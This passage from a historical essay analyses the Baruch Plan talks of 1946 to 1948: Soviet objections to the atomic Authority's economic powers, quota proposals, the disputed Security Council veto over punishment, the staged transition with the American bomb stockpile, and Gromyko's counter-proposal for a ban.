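Gromyko argued most directly against the Authority's economic powers in a speech to the Security Council on 5 March 1947, printed in the journal International Organization as *Statement by the Soviet Representative on the Security Council* (Gromyko, 1947). He expected that the majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions, and that the Soviet Union could not count on its goodwill. His government therefore could not let "the fate of its national economy" pass to that body, in the words of a press report, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. He also rejected unlimited access for inspectors to all equipment and operations. That August, seven members of a Commission committee adopted detailed proposals for the agency. Gromyko called the proposals an extension of the American programme and a threat to national sovereignty, according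 to the Greymouth Evening Star's *Russia Rejects Atomic Energy Control Plan* (1947).

By the following summer his language was harsher. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he described the proposed Authority as a kind of world trust that would obey American industrialists and financiers, and joked that it only needed a retired American general at its head. He told the Council that the Soviet government had no intention of letting any branch of its economy come under foreign control, and that if other governments saw the question differently, that was their affair.

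Some of this was propaganda. American mining companies had lobbied Baruch against international management of their mines, which they would have had little reason to do if they had expected to run the Authority. But Gromyko was right about the votes, and the consultants had already accepted his point about the economy where their own country was concerned. They had rejected a complete international monopoly partly because it would have changed American industrial practice "quite disadvantageously". In the Soviet Union the state owned all industry and planned it centrally, so an outside body with the power to choose sites for plants and ration fuel would have been at least as disruptive there.

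The objection would also have grown stronger as atomic power became more useful. In 1946 the Authority would have controlled some mines and a few plants that made nothing for the civilian economy. If atomic energy had later supplied a large part of the world's electricity, the Authority would have owned or fueled every plant that produced it, and more of each member's economy would have depended on a body that member did not control.

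Baruch had offered a limited assurance on this point, promising "as little interference as may be" with countries' economic plans and with existing private, corporate and state relationships. The mention of economic plans was presumably meant for Moscow. But the promise applied only after the Authority had all the control it needed. Baruch also had little patience with objections based on sovereignty, and told the Commission that people were unwilling to be put off with talk of "narrow sovereignty, which is today's phrase for yesterday's isolation".

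The American delegation later defended the disputed powers rather than reducing them. By Gromyko's account, it criticised the Soviet inspection proposals of June 1947 because they did not let the international agency own atomic plants, manage them or license new ones. This criticism was based on the consultants' argument against relying on inspection alone. The Commission's second report set some limits on the agency's inspections and surveys, but Gromyko thought its proposals interfered in national economies even more crudely than those in the first. According to OSTI, the United States never considered concessions on the Authority itself, although American officials disagreed about the veto.

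### Quotas

If the Soviet Union feared being outvoted, the treaty could have left less to a vote by fixing in advance how much ore each country would mine, or how much fuel and how many plants it would have. These quotas would have set the strategic balance in figures that a majority could not later change. According to a United Nations index to the Commission's documents, the American proposals had themselves covered prices and quotas for the materials the Authority would sell or lease.

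The figures were never provided. In the General Assembly's political committee in the autumn of 1948, the Swedish delegate, Rickard Sandler, pointed out that the questions of where to put the plants and how to distribute the quotas were still unsolved, according to a UN summary record. He also complained that the Commission had not produced a draft treaty, although that was part of its job.

By then some delegates wanted quotas to do more than divide up the fuel. One argued that a fair division of ore and fuel among countries would make international ownership unnecessary and so end the deadlock. India supported much of the majority's plan, but its delegate, Vijaya Lakshmi Pandit, would not agree to put uranium under international ownership while oil stayed in private hands with no international control. She thought full inspection and control of production would be safe enough. Resistance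 to the Authority's property rights therefore extended beyond the Soviet bloc, and a quota system might have let countries such as India support control without giving up their minerals.

Soviet officials considered quotas and turned them down. The *Draft Directive on the Establishment of a Quota System for Atomic Production* (1948), written in November and marked "approved" by hand, told the Soviet delegation not to refuse to discuss quotas, but to keep the discussion exploratory and agree to nothing. The delegates were to find out what the other powers wanted and keep returning to a ban on atomic weapons. The directive comes from Stalin's personal papers, which the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces, so it is better evidence of Moscow's intentions than Gromyko's speeches are.

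The paper called it a mistake to think that quotas could be used against the American plan for an agency with property rights, which suggests that somebody on the Soviet side had thought so. It argued that a quota system would not get rid of the agency, and might even give the Americans and British an opportunity to demand one. It also argued that quotas agreed before a ban would not stop either country from using atomic energy for war. Without a ban, according to the paper, any control body would become "a tool of the Anglo-Americans against the USSR", and somebody added by hand that the Anglo-Americans had a large quantity of atomic bombs.

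The directive does not estimate the quota the Soviet Union might have received, or what the fuel would have been worth to it. A generous quota would not have resolved either of the objections in the directive, because the United States would still have had its bombs and the agency would still have owned the plants.

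## Punishment without a veto

Lilienthal's consultants designed the Authority to warn of violations, but left open how other governments should respond. They thought the answer was probably war. OSTI says they kept silent on enforcement because they did not want to propose terms that suggested mistrust of the Soviet Union. Wu instead explains that Conant had told them at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and that one consultant thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to comment on such a political question.

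Baruch thought that a plan without penalties gave too little security. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed adding them. Lilienthal admitted that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson argued that nobody could have absolute security. Among the military chiefs, General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that sanctions would work or that other countries would accept them, while General Spaatz of the Army Air Forces favoured them.

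Truman sided with Baruch. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he recalled the Manchurian crisis of 1931 and 1932, and reasoned that the Second World War would not have happened if Stimson, then Secretary of State, had been able to threaten Japan with force. The example does not fit the veto very well, because the United States was outside the League of Nations and so no other country's vote had blocked Stimson.

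### What Baruch demanded

Baruch told the Commission that the treaty should fix penalties for five kinds of violation:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- illegally possessing or separating atomic material suitable for a bomb;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without the Authority's licence, or in breach of it.

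The listed violations range from destroying a city to obstructing a geologist, but Baruch did not scale the penalties to their severity. In his speech he left it to the nations to decide how severe the penalties should be, but he wanted them to follow a violation quickly and without fail. He also suggested that the United Nations could hold individuals responsible on the principles of the Nuremberg trial, then under way, though the Allies had been able to try German leaders there only after winning the war.

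Baruch wanted to suspend the permanent members' veto only for atomic violations. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the Commission. He called punishment the very heart of the security system, yet none of his fourteen numbered clauses deals with penalties or the veto.

Later accounts often present Baruch's demand as more definite than it was. *The Quick and the Dead* (Williams, 2005) describes the punishment as automatic, but Baruch did not use that word, and a Council without a veto would still have had to meet and vote.

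Baruch's speech neither named atomic attack as a penalty for violators nor ruled it out, though the plan is also often said to have threatened it. His advisers discussed the idea in private. Admiral Leahy, Truman's military chief of staff, advised Baruch to seek a treaty that outlawed the use of atomic bombs except in retaliation for an unlawful atomic attack, and then only if a majority of the Council authorised it. Such a treaty would not have allowed an atomic attack on a country that had seized a plant but not used a bomb.

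Baruch's deputy, Hancock, was not sure that Americans would carry out such a threat. His *Memorandum of Conversation* records a talk with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April 1946. Oppenheimer had great faith that the American people would act quickly against a violator. But Hancock remembered that everyone had known about German and Japanese rearmament and done nothing, and he thought that using atomic bombs because another country had broken the rules would put a great strain on "the moral fibre of America". He called this the crux of the issue.

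### A seized plant

A government might send soldiers into a plutonium plant that the Authority runs on its territory and expel the foreign staff. One member of the group that drafted the Acheson–Lilienthal Report imagined a case much like this in a country he called Ruritania. According to Wu, he thought Ruritania would need about a year to make a bomb, much as Baruch estimated. Meanwhile, the other member countries would go to war against it with conventional weapons, targeting the plant first.

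If the veto still applied, the Council's response would depend on who had seized the plant. The Council could order sanctions or force within days against a small country without a powerful friend. If the culprit was the Soviet Union or a country it wanted to protect, a Soviet veto would block any Council action. The other governments would still have most of the year left to cut off trade, mobilise, take over the Authority's plants on their own soil, or attack. But they would have no Council mandate, and their legal case would be doubtful. Article 51 of the Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a government that occupies a plant in its own country has not yet attacked anyone.

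Without the veto, the same meeting would have ended with a majority vote to punish the violator, but the Council had no army to enforce the decision. As long as only the United States had atomic bombs, any atomic attack would have had to come from it. Such an attack would hardly have been necessary against Ruritania, and it might have started a general war if used against the Soviet Union. In *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, a letter to Truman, Secretary of Commerce Wallace (1946) warned that if the United States destroyed Russia's cities, the Red Army would promptly occupy all of continental Europe. Wallace was arguing against a preventive war, but the Soviet Union could have responded the same way to bombing authorised by the Council.

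The United States might also have violated the agreement by handing Oak Ridge to the Authority and then taking it back. If it had done so while it still had its bombs, a majority could have condemned it, but no country could safely have punished it, so the no-veto clause would have restrained only other countries during that period.

Once the bombs were gone, nobody could have punished a violator quickly. Baruch's delegation discussed this problem with its military advisers in August, according to the Department of State minutes. General Kenney wanted the United States to keep a stockpile in trust for the Security Council. Eberstadt doubted that other nations would accept this, and thought any remaining bombs would have to belong to a United Nations force. General Lemnitzer feared that if no international body had bombs, a nation would have more to gain by building some and using them. Another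 member of the delegation pointed out that if no bombs existed anywhere, everyone would have a longer warning.

General Cabell suggested distributing bomb components among several powers, so that no country could use them alone. Others objected that a great power might veto assembling them, and that the delay would defeat their purpose. Eberstadt proposed moving in stages from an American trusteeship to a United Nations stockpile and finally to no bombs. The meeting adopted none of these proposals. Two months after Baruch had called for swift and sure punishment, his delegation had not decided who would inflict it or with what weapons.

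### Would a vote have made any difference?

Baruch defended the clause by arguing that a country needed more than words before it would give up a "winning" weapon, as the United States was offering to do. Under the existing rules, a permanent member of the Security Council could have signed the treaty, broken it, and then vetoed the punishment. The five permanent members included the countries most likely to build a bomb, so the treaty would have been least dependable against the countries it most needed to restrain. Smaller states would have had to obey a law that the permanent members and their friends could escape.

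Advance agreement on punishment might also have deterred a violation. Leahy thought even the most aggressive nations would hesitate to use atomic bombs if retaliation was practically certain. Giving up the veto was also a concession by the United States. American officials had insisted on the veto when the Charter was drafted because they would not let other countries order American forces into action.

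The columnist Walter Lippmann attacked the clause on 20 June 1946, six days after Baruch's speech. He compared the treaty to the United States Constitution, which does not say what to do if a state secedes. He argued that the only remedy in both cases was war, which no veto could prevent. He also warned that other nations might vote the United States into a war without its consent, and doubted that the Senate could bind a future Congress to fight.

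In his letter to Truman, dated 23 July, Wallace similarly argued that the veto was irrelevant because, if a major power broke the treaty, the others would be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. Papers Past's *Wallace Again* reports that the Department of Commerce published the letter in September because it seemed about to leak.

Acheson, who was inside the government, agreed with this criticism. Ross recorded his views on 2 November in *Memorandum of Conversation*. Acheson said there was no United States marshal who could automatically enforce the law against a great power. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, he said, the world would divide into two blocs and there would be war. He dismissed talk of enforcement as "paper talk". He still thought the treaty obviously needed some enforcement system, as long as nobody relied on it too heavily.

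The critics were right about a seized plant in the Soviet Union. With or without a veto, the other governments would have had to decide whether to fight the same army, and would have had about the same number of months to do it. Baruch's argument that there was no time for debate does little to support his case, because casting a veto takes no longer than casting any other vote. A majority verdict might have made it harder for hesitant governments to ignore the seizure. But Hancock doubted that the United States would have gone to war over German rearmament even with official proof of it.

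The critics' argument is weaker for small violations. If a government had kept the Authority's geologists out of one province, nobody would have gone to war over it or wanted to abandon the treaty. With a veto, a permanent member could have blocked any penalty and then closed another province. A majority vote for economic sanctions could have been useful in such a case, though the Authority alone could also have applied some pressure by refusing to renew the country's fuel leases.

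In its third memorandum on the plan, the delegation partly recognised this difference. According to Wu, it proposed that the Council could enforce the Authority's lesser decisions as procedural matters, which are not subject to the veto. But it still classed wilful interference, along with the use of a bomb, as a serious threat to peace.

The same memorandum offered a possible way out of the dispute by suggesting that the treaty might define "armed attack" to include certain preparations for one. If seizing a plant counted, other countries could have claimed the right to respond in self-defence without asking the Council, and the veto could have stayed. By November, according to Ross, Acheson believed that Baruch's staff were trying to use Article 51 to get away from their position on the veto. He did not think the idea very important. Moscow might not have liked it any better, since the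 United States could then have decided for itself that an attack had begun.

### Why the Soviet Union wanted to keep its veto

A veto could not stop an American attack, but it could stop the Security Council from authorising one. Seven of the Council's eleven votes could pass a decision if no permanent member objected, and in 1946 the Soviet Union could count on only its own vote and Poland's. In *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, Truman (1947) called the Commission's lopsided vote for its first report a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal, but to Soviet officials the result was also a good indication of how a vote on punishing them would go.

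Soviet leaders had to consider that an Authority with a Western majority could report the Soviet Union for wilfully interfering with its surveys. A Council with a similar majority could then authorise a penalty, and the United States could carry it out in the name of international law. The Korean War later showed how useful such a vote could be. In June 1950, while the Soviet delegate was boycotting the Council, it called on members to help South Korea. More than a dozen countries sent troops to fight beside the Americans under the United Nations flag. The United States might have fought without the vote, but it would probably have had fewer allies.

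This strengthens Lippmann and Acheson's criticism. If the clause added little to anyone's ability to punish a great power, Baruch was asking Moscow to give up important political protection for a small gain in American security.

Gromyko told the Commission in July that it would be wrong, and perhaps fatal, to undermine the unanimity of the permanent members. The Americans replied that their proposal applied only to atomic energy and that nations would accept it freely by signing the treaty. The argument was legally sound, but Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom Wu cites, thought it missed the political point. The Charter assumed that the great powers would act together, and the demand to give up the veto on punishment looked to Moscow like an attack on the basis of the post-war settlement.

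American officials also saw that a veto could be useful when their own weapons were at stake. At the August meeting, Kenney proposed that the Military Staff Committee, which consisted of military representatives of the permanent members and reported to the Security Council, should check whether the conditions for disposing of the American bombs had been met. According to the State Department minutes, he saw retaining the veto as an advantage of this arrangement, and Eberstadt thought the suggestion very good.

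### A public demand

Baruch announced his position on the veto in his opening speech, before the world's press. *Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), a report in New Zealand's *Press*, said the Americans wanted no veto "in the authority controlling atomic energy", which blurred the difference between punishing violators and running the Authority from day to day. When a reporter asked Truman about the veto on 20 June, he endorsed all the provisions of Baruch's proposal, according to the Truman Library transcript (1946). Any later concession would have been a public retreat for both men.

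Some officials preferred to leave enforcement for later. Doyle (1946), in *Memorandum by Mr. James E. Doyle*, advised Acheson that the talks should keep to the Authority's functions and that it was unwise to take up enforcement yet. But Hancock told the August meeting that Baruch's delegation had no intention whatever of compromising on the plan's basic principles, though he had been careful not to say so in public.

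The quarrel with Wallace made a retreat still harder. Truman demanded Wallace's resignation on 20 September. On 2 October Baruch told a press conference that Wallace's account of the plan was either "misinformation or complete distortion", according to the editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. Wallace retorted that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had created the impasse. Baruch's attitude was not the only obstacle, because the Soviet Union also objected to the Authority's economic powers and to the American bombs. But by November, Acheson told Ross, even Baruch's associate Herbert Swope was sick of the argument over sanctions and the veto. Acheson had also heard that the British disagreed with Baruch. He thought Baruch's emphasis on enforcement had left the United States with an insoluble problem.

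In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed an amendment under which the control body would decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought the Americans should have asked which cases those were, because that would have moved the discussion from the veto to the powers of the control body, a much less sensitive subject. Wu blames Baruch for missing the opportunity, but Baruch had already resigned, so the mistake was presumably his successors'. Bechhoefer concluded that the American stand had let the Soviet Union oppose the plan "for the wrong reason". Gromyko could defend the Charter instead of explaining how much inspection his government would accept.

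## The stages, and the American monopoly while they lasted

Baruch's penalties could only have applied once a treaty was in force, and the Authority would then have needed years to become fully effective. For most of that time the United States would have kept its bombs and could have gone on making more. Acheson's committee had accepted this in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, before Baruch made his changes to the plan.

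### Why the consultants wrote about stages

Lilienthal's consultants at first wrote almost nothing about the transition. According to Wu, their draft stated only that a survey of raw materials had to come first, because the Authority could not work without one. When they showed the draft to Acheson's committee, Bush, Conant and Groves wanted more detail on the transition. Bush argued that because the United States had demobilised, moving to international control in a single step would leave the Soviet Union, with its large armies, the stronger side. Groves wanted the stages to be as explicit as possible, to show where Americans would "come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them".

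Acheson saw the early stages as a test. If other countries kept to the rules in the first stage, the Authority would go on to the next, and if they showed bad faith, it would stop. He also expected crises with the Soviet Union over other matters, any of which might wreck the scheme halfway, and he did not want the United States to have given up its lead by then.

The consultants were unhappy about this. They had no illusions about the Soviet Union and agreed that the change had to be orderly, but they thought writing distrust into the proposal was bad tactics. They would have preferred to let the stages emerge in negotiation, so that the plan did not look American-made. They wrote the new section themselves because they thought somebody else would if they refused.

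The fourth and last section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* treated the timing of most American concessions as a matter for bargaining. It said the timing might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether the plan worked. The technical report could therefore be finished without settling the political question of timing. Bechhoefer later called that question perhaps the most fundamental difference between the Soviet and Western positions.

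### From the first talks to the last bomb

**Talks.** The United States would have given up information first, before any treaty existed. Delegates to the Commission had to understand the plan and be satisfied that nobody was hiding anything important from them. To see how much this would reveal, the consultants used a list that seven Manhattan Project scientists, chaired by Tolman, had drawn up in December 1945. It divided the project's secrets into those the United States should publish at once, those it should eventually publish for its own security, and those it should keep unless there was international control. The delegates would need nothing from the last group and about a third of the items in the middle one. They would need mostly theory and almost no know-how.

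Even theory could help a rival avoid methods that did not work, settle parts of the design early, and carry out several steps at once. In the covering letter printed with the report by Barnard and colleagues, Acheson's committee qualified its estimate that disclosing the theory would save a rival a year in a five-year programme. It seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could manage such a fast programme, and thought the disclosure would make little difference to a slower one. The consultants were less willing to give a figure, because they did not know how far any rival had got.

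**Ratification.** Governments would then ratify a charter, which in the United States required the consent of Congress. The new Authority would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge, but not the industrial know-how or the details of how to build the bomb. It could open laboratories and begin to allow the use of radioactive tracers and small research reactors.

The Authority's first major task would be to find the world's uranium and thorium and bring them under control. The consultants suggested that the charter might require the Authority to certify that it had succeeded in this before it took on certain other functions. Every member would have to hand over what it knew about ore. The charter could also limit the Authority's power to move ore between countries in the early years, which would have left existing American supplies in place.

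**Production plants.** Next the Authority would take over Oak Ridge and Hanford and build similar plants in other countries. It would need the industrial know-how somewhat earlier, to plan the work. The consultants expected this stage to be slow, because building plants and developing skilled staff takes years.

The Authority would learn how to build a bomb only when it was ready to take over research on explosives. Acheson's committee placed this in the last stage. Los Alamos would close or pass to the Authority.

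According to the covering letter, the plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, but not necessarily when the plan was proposed or when the Authority began work. The committee left the choice of stage to the American government, and Baruch chose a late one. In his speech of 14 June, he said that bomb-making would stop and existing bombs would be "disposed of" only after the system of control was in effective operation and punishments were in place. He gave no dates and left the charter to define the stages.

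The word "disposed" was also vague. Wu explains that in the Commission's first report, disposal meant dismantling the bombs and using their nuclear fuel for peaceful purposes. Who would hold the fuel afterwards therefore mattered a good deal. Baruch had told the Commission that his country stood ready to "proscribe and destroy" the weapon. But according to State Department minutes, Admiral Turner pointed out at a meeting of Baruch's delegation that the United States had made no definite commitment to destroy its stocks.

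The table lists the steps in order. The consultants described only the American position if the plan broke down. The Soviet position is inferred from what each side would have held, assuming the Soviet Union had not finished its own bomb.

| Stage | The United States discloses or gives up | The Soviet Union discloses or gives up | American breakdown position | Soviet breakdown position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
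| Talks | The theory that delegates need to judge the plan | Nothing | All its bombs and plants, with production continuing | Its own programme, perhaps up to a year further on |
| Ratification | Most other scientific knowledge, and a promise to hand over the rest later | A promise to hand over ore and dangerous plants, and to admit the Authority's staff | The same, with a smaller lead in science | Its own programme, with more science to draw on |
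| Ore survey | Its knowledge of ore, and control of its supplies | Its knowledge of ore, control of its supplies, and access for foreign geologists | Bombs, plants and existing stocks, plus a map of Soviet ore | Mines it could take back, but no bombs and fewer secrets |
| Production plants | Industrial know-how, and ownership of Oak Ridge and Hanford | Any production plants of its own | Bombs, and plants at home that it could seize | Little at first. Later, perhaps, an Authority plant that it could seize, about a year from a bomb |
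| Research on explosives | Bomb design and the work of Los Alamos | Any weapons research of its own | Any remaining bombs, and the most experienced designers | A plant on its soil, and whatever its citizens had learned at the Authority |
| Disposal of bombs | Its bombs, and the right to make more | Nothing further | Plants and experience, but no bombs | Similar plants if the Authority had spread them evenly, but less experience |

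The consultants openly acknowledged that plants like Oak Ridge and Hanford would remain in the United States throughout the transition, so if the effort collapsed the country would "at all times be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They added that this position would depend on material things, and less and less on keeping others ignorant. The United States would therefore have lost its lead in knowledge before its lead in plants and bombs.

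The Soviet Union would have been in its weakest position just after the ore survey, when it had already opened its territory to foreign geologists but the Authority had not yet built a plant there.

Neither American document set a date for the Soviet Union to stop its bomb programme. If Baruch's ban on unlicensed dangerous projects took effect at ratification, Soviet engineers would have had to stop work while Oak Ridge and Hanford went on supplying American bombs. If it took effect only when the Authority took over production plants, the Soviet Union could have continued its programme throughout the survey and might have had a bomb before the Americans gave up theirs. Either date would have been hard for one of the two governments to accept.

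### How many bombs there were

By 9 August 1945 the United States had used every atomic device it had finished, one in a test in New Mexico and two on Japan. It built up its stock slowly after that. Zaidi and Dafoe give these figures:

- January 1946: about 7 bombs;
- end of 1947: 13;
- 1948: 50;
- 1949: more than 100.

At the end of 1945, the United States can hardly have had more bombs than the seven or so it had in January 1946. These bombs were not ready to drop. In *The “Immediate Cessation of Bomb Manufacture” (1946)*, Wellerstein (2012) tells a reader in a reply that the United States had no assembled weapons in stock through 1947, only the fissionable material and the other parts.

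Very few people in Washington knew how many bombs the United States had. Zaidi and Dafoe write that nobody in the government had a clear idea of the number in 1946, though Groves must have been an exception, since his organisation made the bombs. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when Lilienthal, who by then ran the American atomic programme, told him how few there were. A military plan of January 1946 assumed that 196 bombs were available, about 28 times the real number. General Curtis LeMay, who ran research and development for the air staff, complained that secrecy made it hard to plan at all. Wellerstein is not sure whether even Tolman, Baruch's scientific adviser, knew the size of the stock.

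American officials were therefore arguing about when to give up an arsenal that most of them thought was much larger than it was. This probably made early concessions look like a greater sacrifice. But the plants mattered more than the bombs, and they kept running. Between January 1946 and 1949, while the Commission talked, the stockpile grew at least fourteenfold. The United States broke no promise, because it had never agreed to stop production, but each year it was in a stronger position if the talks failed, even though no stage of the plan had begun.

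### July and August 1946

On 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. On 25 July the task force there exploded a second bomb under water. The tests were meant to find out what atomic weapons did to ships. Truman had approved them in January, so they were not a response to anything that happened in the Commission. Observers from other countries, including the Soviet Union, watched them. The tests used up two bombs when the country had about ten.

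Wallace wrote to Truman two days before the second explosion. In his letter, which the website History Matters reproduces, he asked how American actions since the defeat of Japan must appear to other nations. He cited the Bikini tests, continued bomb production, $13 billion for the armed services, new long-range bombers, and air bases spread over half the globe. He thought it must look as if the United States was "only paying lip service to peace at the conference table".

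Truman, however, wrote to Baruch that same month that the United States should not under any circumstances "throw away our gun" until it was sure that the rest of the world could not arm against it. American Foreign Relations presents this as the reason he could not accept Gromyko's proposal. His condition was also stricter than the one in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, whose sponsors thought absolute security impossible. If Truman meant his words literally, his condition for giving up the bombs might never have been met.

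Leahy gave Baruch even stricter advice. He said that the United States should sign no treaty limiting its bomb production until inspectors had tested their methods and found them effective. He also wanted the Allies to ratify peace treaties with all their former enemies first. Baruch left this second condition out of his speech. It would have caused a long delay, since most of the Allies signed a peace treaty with Japan only in 1951, and the wartime powers did not reach a final settlement with Germany until 1990.

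On 1 August Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act. Its main purpose was domestic, to move the American programme from the army to a commission of five civilians, which took over at the start of 1947 with Lilienthal as chairman. But Congress had rewritten the part on secrecy after the news of the Canadian spy ring, and changed its title from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information". Under the Act, information about making atomic weapons was secret from the moment anyone produced it, and stayed secret unless officials released it. The British and Canadians lost their access too.

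The Act still allowed for the Baruch Plan, because a later treaty approved by Congress or the Senate would have overridden the Act's terms. But it made any faster sequence harder. Truman could no longer offer industrial know-how as a sign of good faith during the talks, since the law made him wait until Congress had declared that effective safeguards existed. Baruch had little room to bargain on this, because the Senate had passed its version on 1 June without a recorded vote against it.

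### A hidden veto?

Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the order of the stages gave the United States a hidden veto over the whole process. On their account, the Baruch Plan began with a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would give nothing comparable in return. Once the United States had the information, it could abandon the process and lose little.

Wallace made much the same argument in his July letter, writing that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium. The United States, he argued, was asking to see both cards at once before deciding whether to go on with the game. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, also focused on the stages in the Soviet press's first detailed attack on the plan. It asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the transition.

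Zaidi and Dafoe overstate the imbalance at the first step. Baruch asked for a survey of the whole world's supplies, and the consultants had said that all members would have to share what they knew about ore. This would have been awkward for Washington, which was keeping its attempt to corner the uranium supply secret. In December 1945 Groves claimed that a trust set up by the United States and its wartime partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's output. The consultants also thought that the Authority might need, in its earliest days, to keep records of what the American production plants were doing. A competent engineer could have used those records to make a fair guess at the number of bombs. The Americans would also have handed over most of their science by the time of the survey.

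The veto did not originate with Baruch, and it was not very well hidden. The consultants had called control of raw materials the Authority's first job, and in March the State Department had published their remarks about America's favourable position. Baruch offered every delegation a copy of the report at the end of his speech.

Even so, the argument is largely right about the middle of the process, because the two sides would have learned different things. The Soviet Union would have gained knowledge that helped it build a bomb in a few years' time. The United States would have learned where Soviet mines were, and perhaps a good deal about Soviet industry, when its military planners were finding it very hard to choose targets in the Soviet Union. Either country could have walked out after the survey. The Soviet Union could then have taken back its mines, but the United States would still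 have known where they were and would have been the only one of the two with atomic bombs.

The Americans faced one formal check. The Commission's first report proposed that the Commission should supervise the transition and decide when one stage was complete and the next could begin. As the Commission voted by simple majority, neither Washington nor Moscow could have blocked that decision. If the majority had declared the ore survey complete and the United States had then refused to hand over Oak Ridge, it would have openly broken a treaty it had designed, in front of its allies. That would have harmed the United States more than Zaidi and Dafoe allow for. But the majority usually sided with Washington and might not have put it in that position, and a vote could not have forced the American army to leave Oak Ridge.

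After Senator Vandenberg objected to the wording of the General Assembly's resolution, Byrnes promised that the stages would assure "a balance of security" among the nations taking part. The Commission never worked out what such a balance would require. In its third report, in May 1948, it repeated the paragraph on stages from its first report word for word and explained that more detail would be useless until governments agreed on the basic principles of control.

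### The case against disarming first

Baruch answered his critics in an October 1946 speech at Freedom House in New York. He asked why America alone should make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament in the cause of good will". He said every country should take part if the sacrifice was to be equal.

The reasoning behind this was strong. The United States could have dismantled its bombs within weeks, but nobody could have found out that quickly whether another country was building some. If it had disarmed first, as Gromyko proposed, and the talks on control had then failed, it would have given up its main answer to the Soviet army in exchange for a promise. Wu notes that the Soviet side recognised that an agreement to destroy the bombs did not guarantee a second agreement on control. The danger was real because the Soviet bomb programme was well under way.

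This is an argument against giving up the bombs, but the United States could have offered only to stop making new ones. Baruch's delegation considered the idea, and on 4 October Tolman sent Hancock a memorandum about it, which Wellerstein found in the National Archives. Some people had suggested that the Soviet Union would hardly accept controls proposed by a country that was still enlarging its arsenal. Tolman advised against a halt because he expected the Soviets to reply that production was continuing in secret, or that the Americans already had plenty of bombs. He also thought that resuming production later would have a serious effect on international relations.

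Tolman saw that the charge of secret production would draw attention to the need for inspection. The Americans could have invited inspectors to watch the halt. Bush and Groves's November 1945 scheme for storing the material as bars had already allowed for international inspectors. An inspected halt would have given Moscow something at the start instead of at the end, and would have shown whether the Soviet government was ready to open any of its own plants in return.

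How much the United States would have given up depends on what it stopped. Wellerstein thinks that a halt to bomb-making alone would hardly have changed American strength, as long as the plants kept producing fissionable material. Soviet officials could have seen this too, and might have dismissed the offer for that reason. Shutting down Oak Ridge and Hanford as well would have been a real sacrifice, because it would have limited the stockpile to roughly what the existing material could supply, perhaps one or two dozen bombs instead of the more than 100 the United States had in 1949. Even then, no other country would have had a bomb until August 1949.

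## The Soviet counter-proposals and the votes

Five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko presented the Commission with the Soviet alternative, under which governments would ban atomic weapons first and work out how to control atomic energy afterwards. Over the next two years the Soviet Union changed its position on control several times, but until the autumn of 1948 it insisted that the ban come first.

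### A ban without inspectors

The main part of the Gromyko proposal was a treaty that any state could sign and that would never expire. The official text, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), is three pages long. Governments that signed it would undertake:

- never to use atomic weapons in any circumstances;
- not to make or store them;
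- to destroy all their atomic weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty's entry into force.

Gromyko's proposal treated any violation as a grave crime against humanity, as he reminded the UN Security Council in June 1948, but it left the penalties to national law. Each government would have six months to enact them. The American bombs would therefore have been gone three months before any country had to have penalties in place for making new ones. National law was also a weak safeguard against a government's own bomb programme, because the government would have had to prosecute itself.

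Gromyko also proposed two committees. One would arrange the exchange of scientific information. The columnist Dorothy Thompson noticed that this included methods of industrial production, which Washington meant to withhold until safeguards existed. In *Russia's atom proposal is a step backward* (1946), she took this to cover the know-how for making bombs. The other committee would draw up a system of control and sanctions to enforce the ban. But no government would have been obliged to accept that system, and if the committee failed, the ban would have stayed in force with nobody to check compliance. The Security Council would have overseen both committees, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, so the Soviet Union could have vetoed any control system it disliked.

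The United States refused to disarm before anyone could look for a Soviet bomb programme. In *A forerunner of the NPT?*, Goldschmidt, who was scientific adviser to the French delegation, calls the Soviet proposal tantamount to unilateral American disarmament. He thinks a later Soviet proposal closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968.

The Soviet Union could not have been sure of American compliance either. The sociologist Shils points out in *The Failure of the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission* (1948) that Soviet delegates never specified what destroying a bomb meant. It could have meant exploding the bomb, or scrapping only the casing and mechanism and keeping the fissionable material. The proposed treaty also would not have closed Oak Ridge or Hanford. If the United States had kept its material and its plants, it could have built new bombs fairly quickly.

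In late July other delegates pressed Gromyko to explain how his ban would work. He replied that countries had already shown they could outlaw weapons such as poison gas. Eelco van Kleffens of the Netherlands responded with a list of bans that had failed, according to *Soviet's Proposal* (1946), a report in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times. He said about thirty countries had signed the 1925 protocol against gas and bacteria, yet all the major states had continued their research and held large stocks during the war. Gas was a poor precedent for Gromyko's purpose because the main powers in Europe had kept enough of it to retaliate, even though they had not used it against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Their restraint supported a ban on using atomic bombs, which Shils thought the United States should have offered as a token of goodwill, but it gave little support to a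 ban on possessing them.

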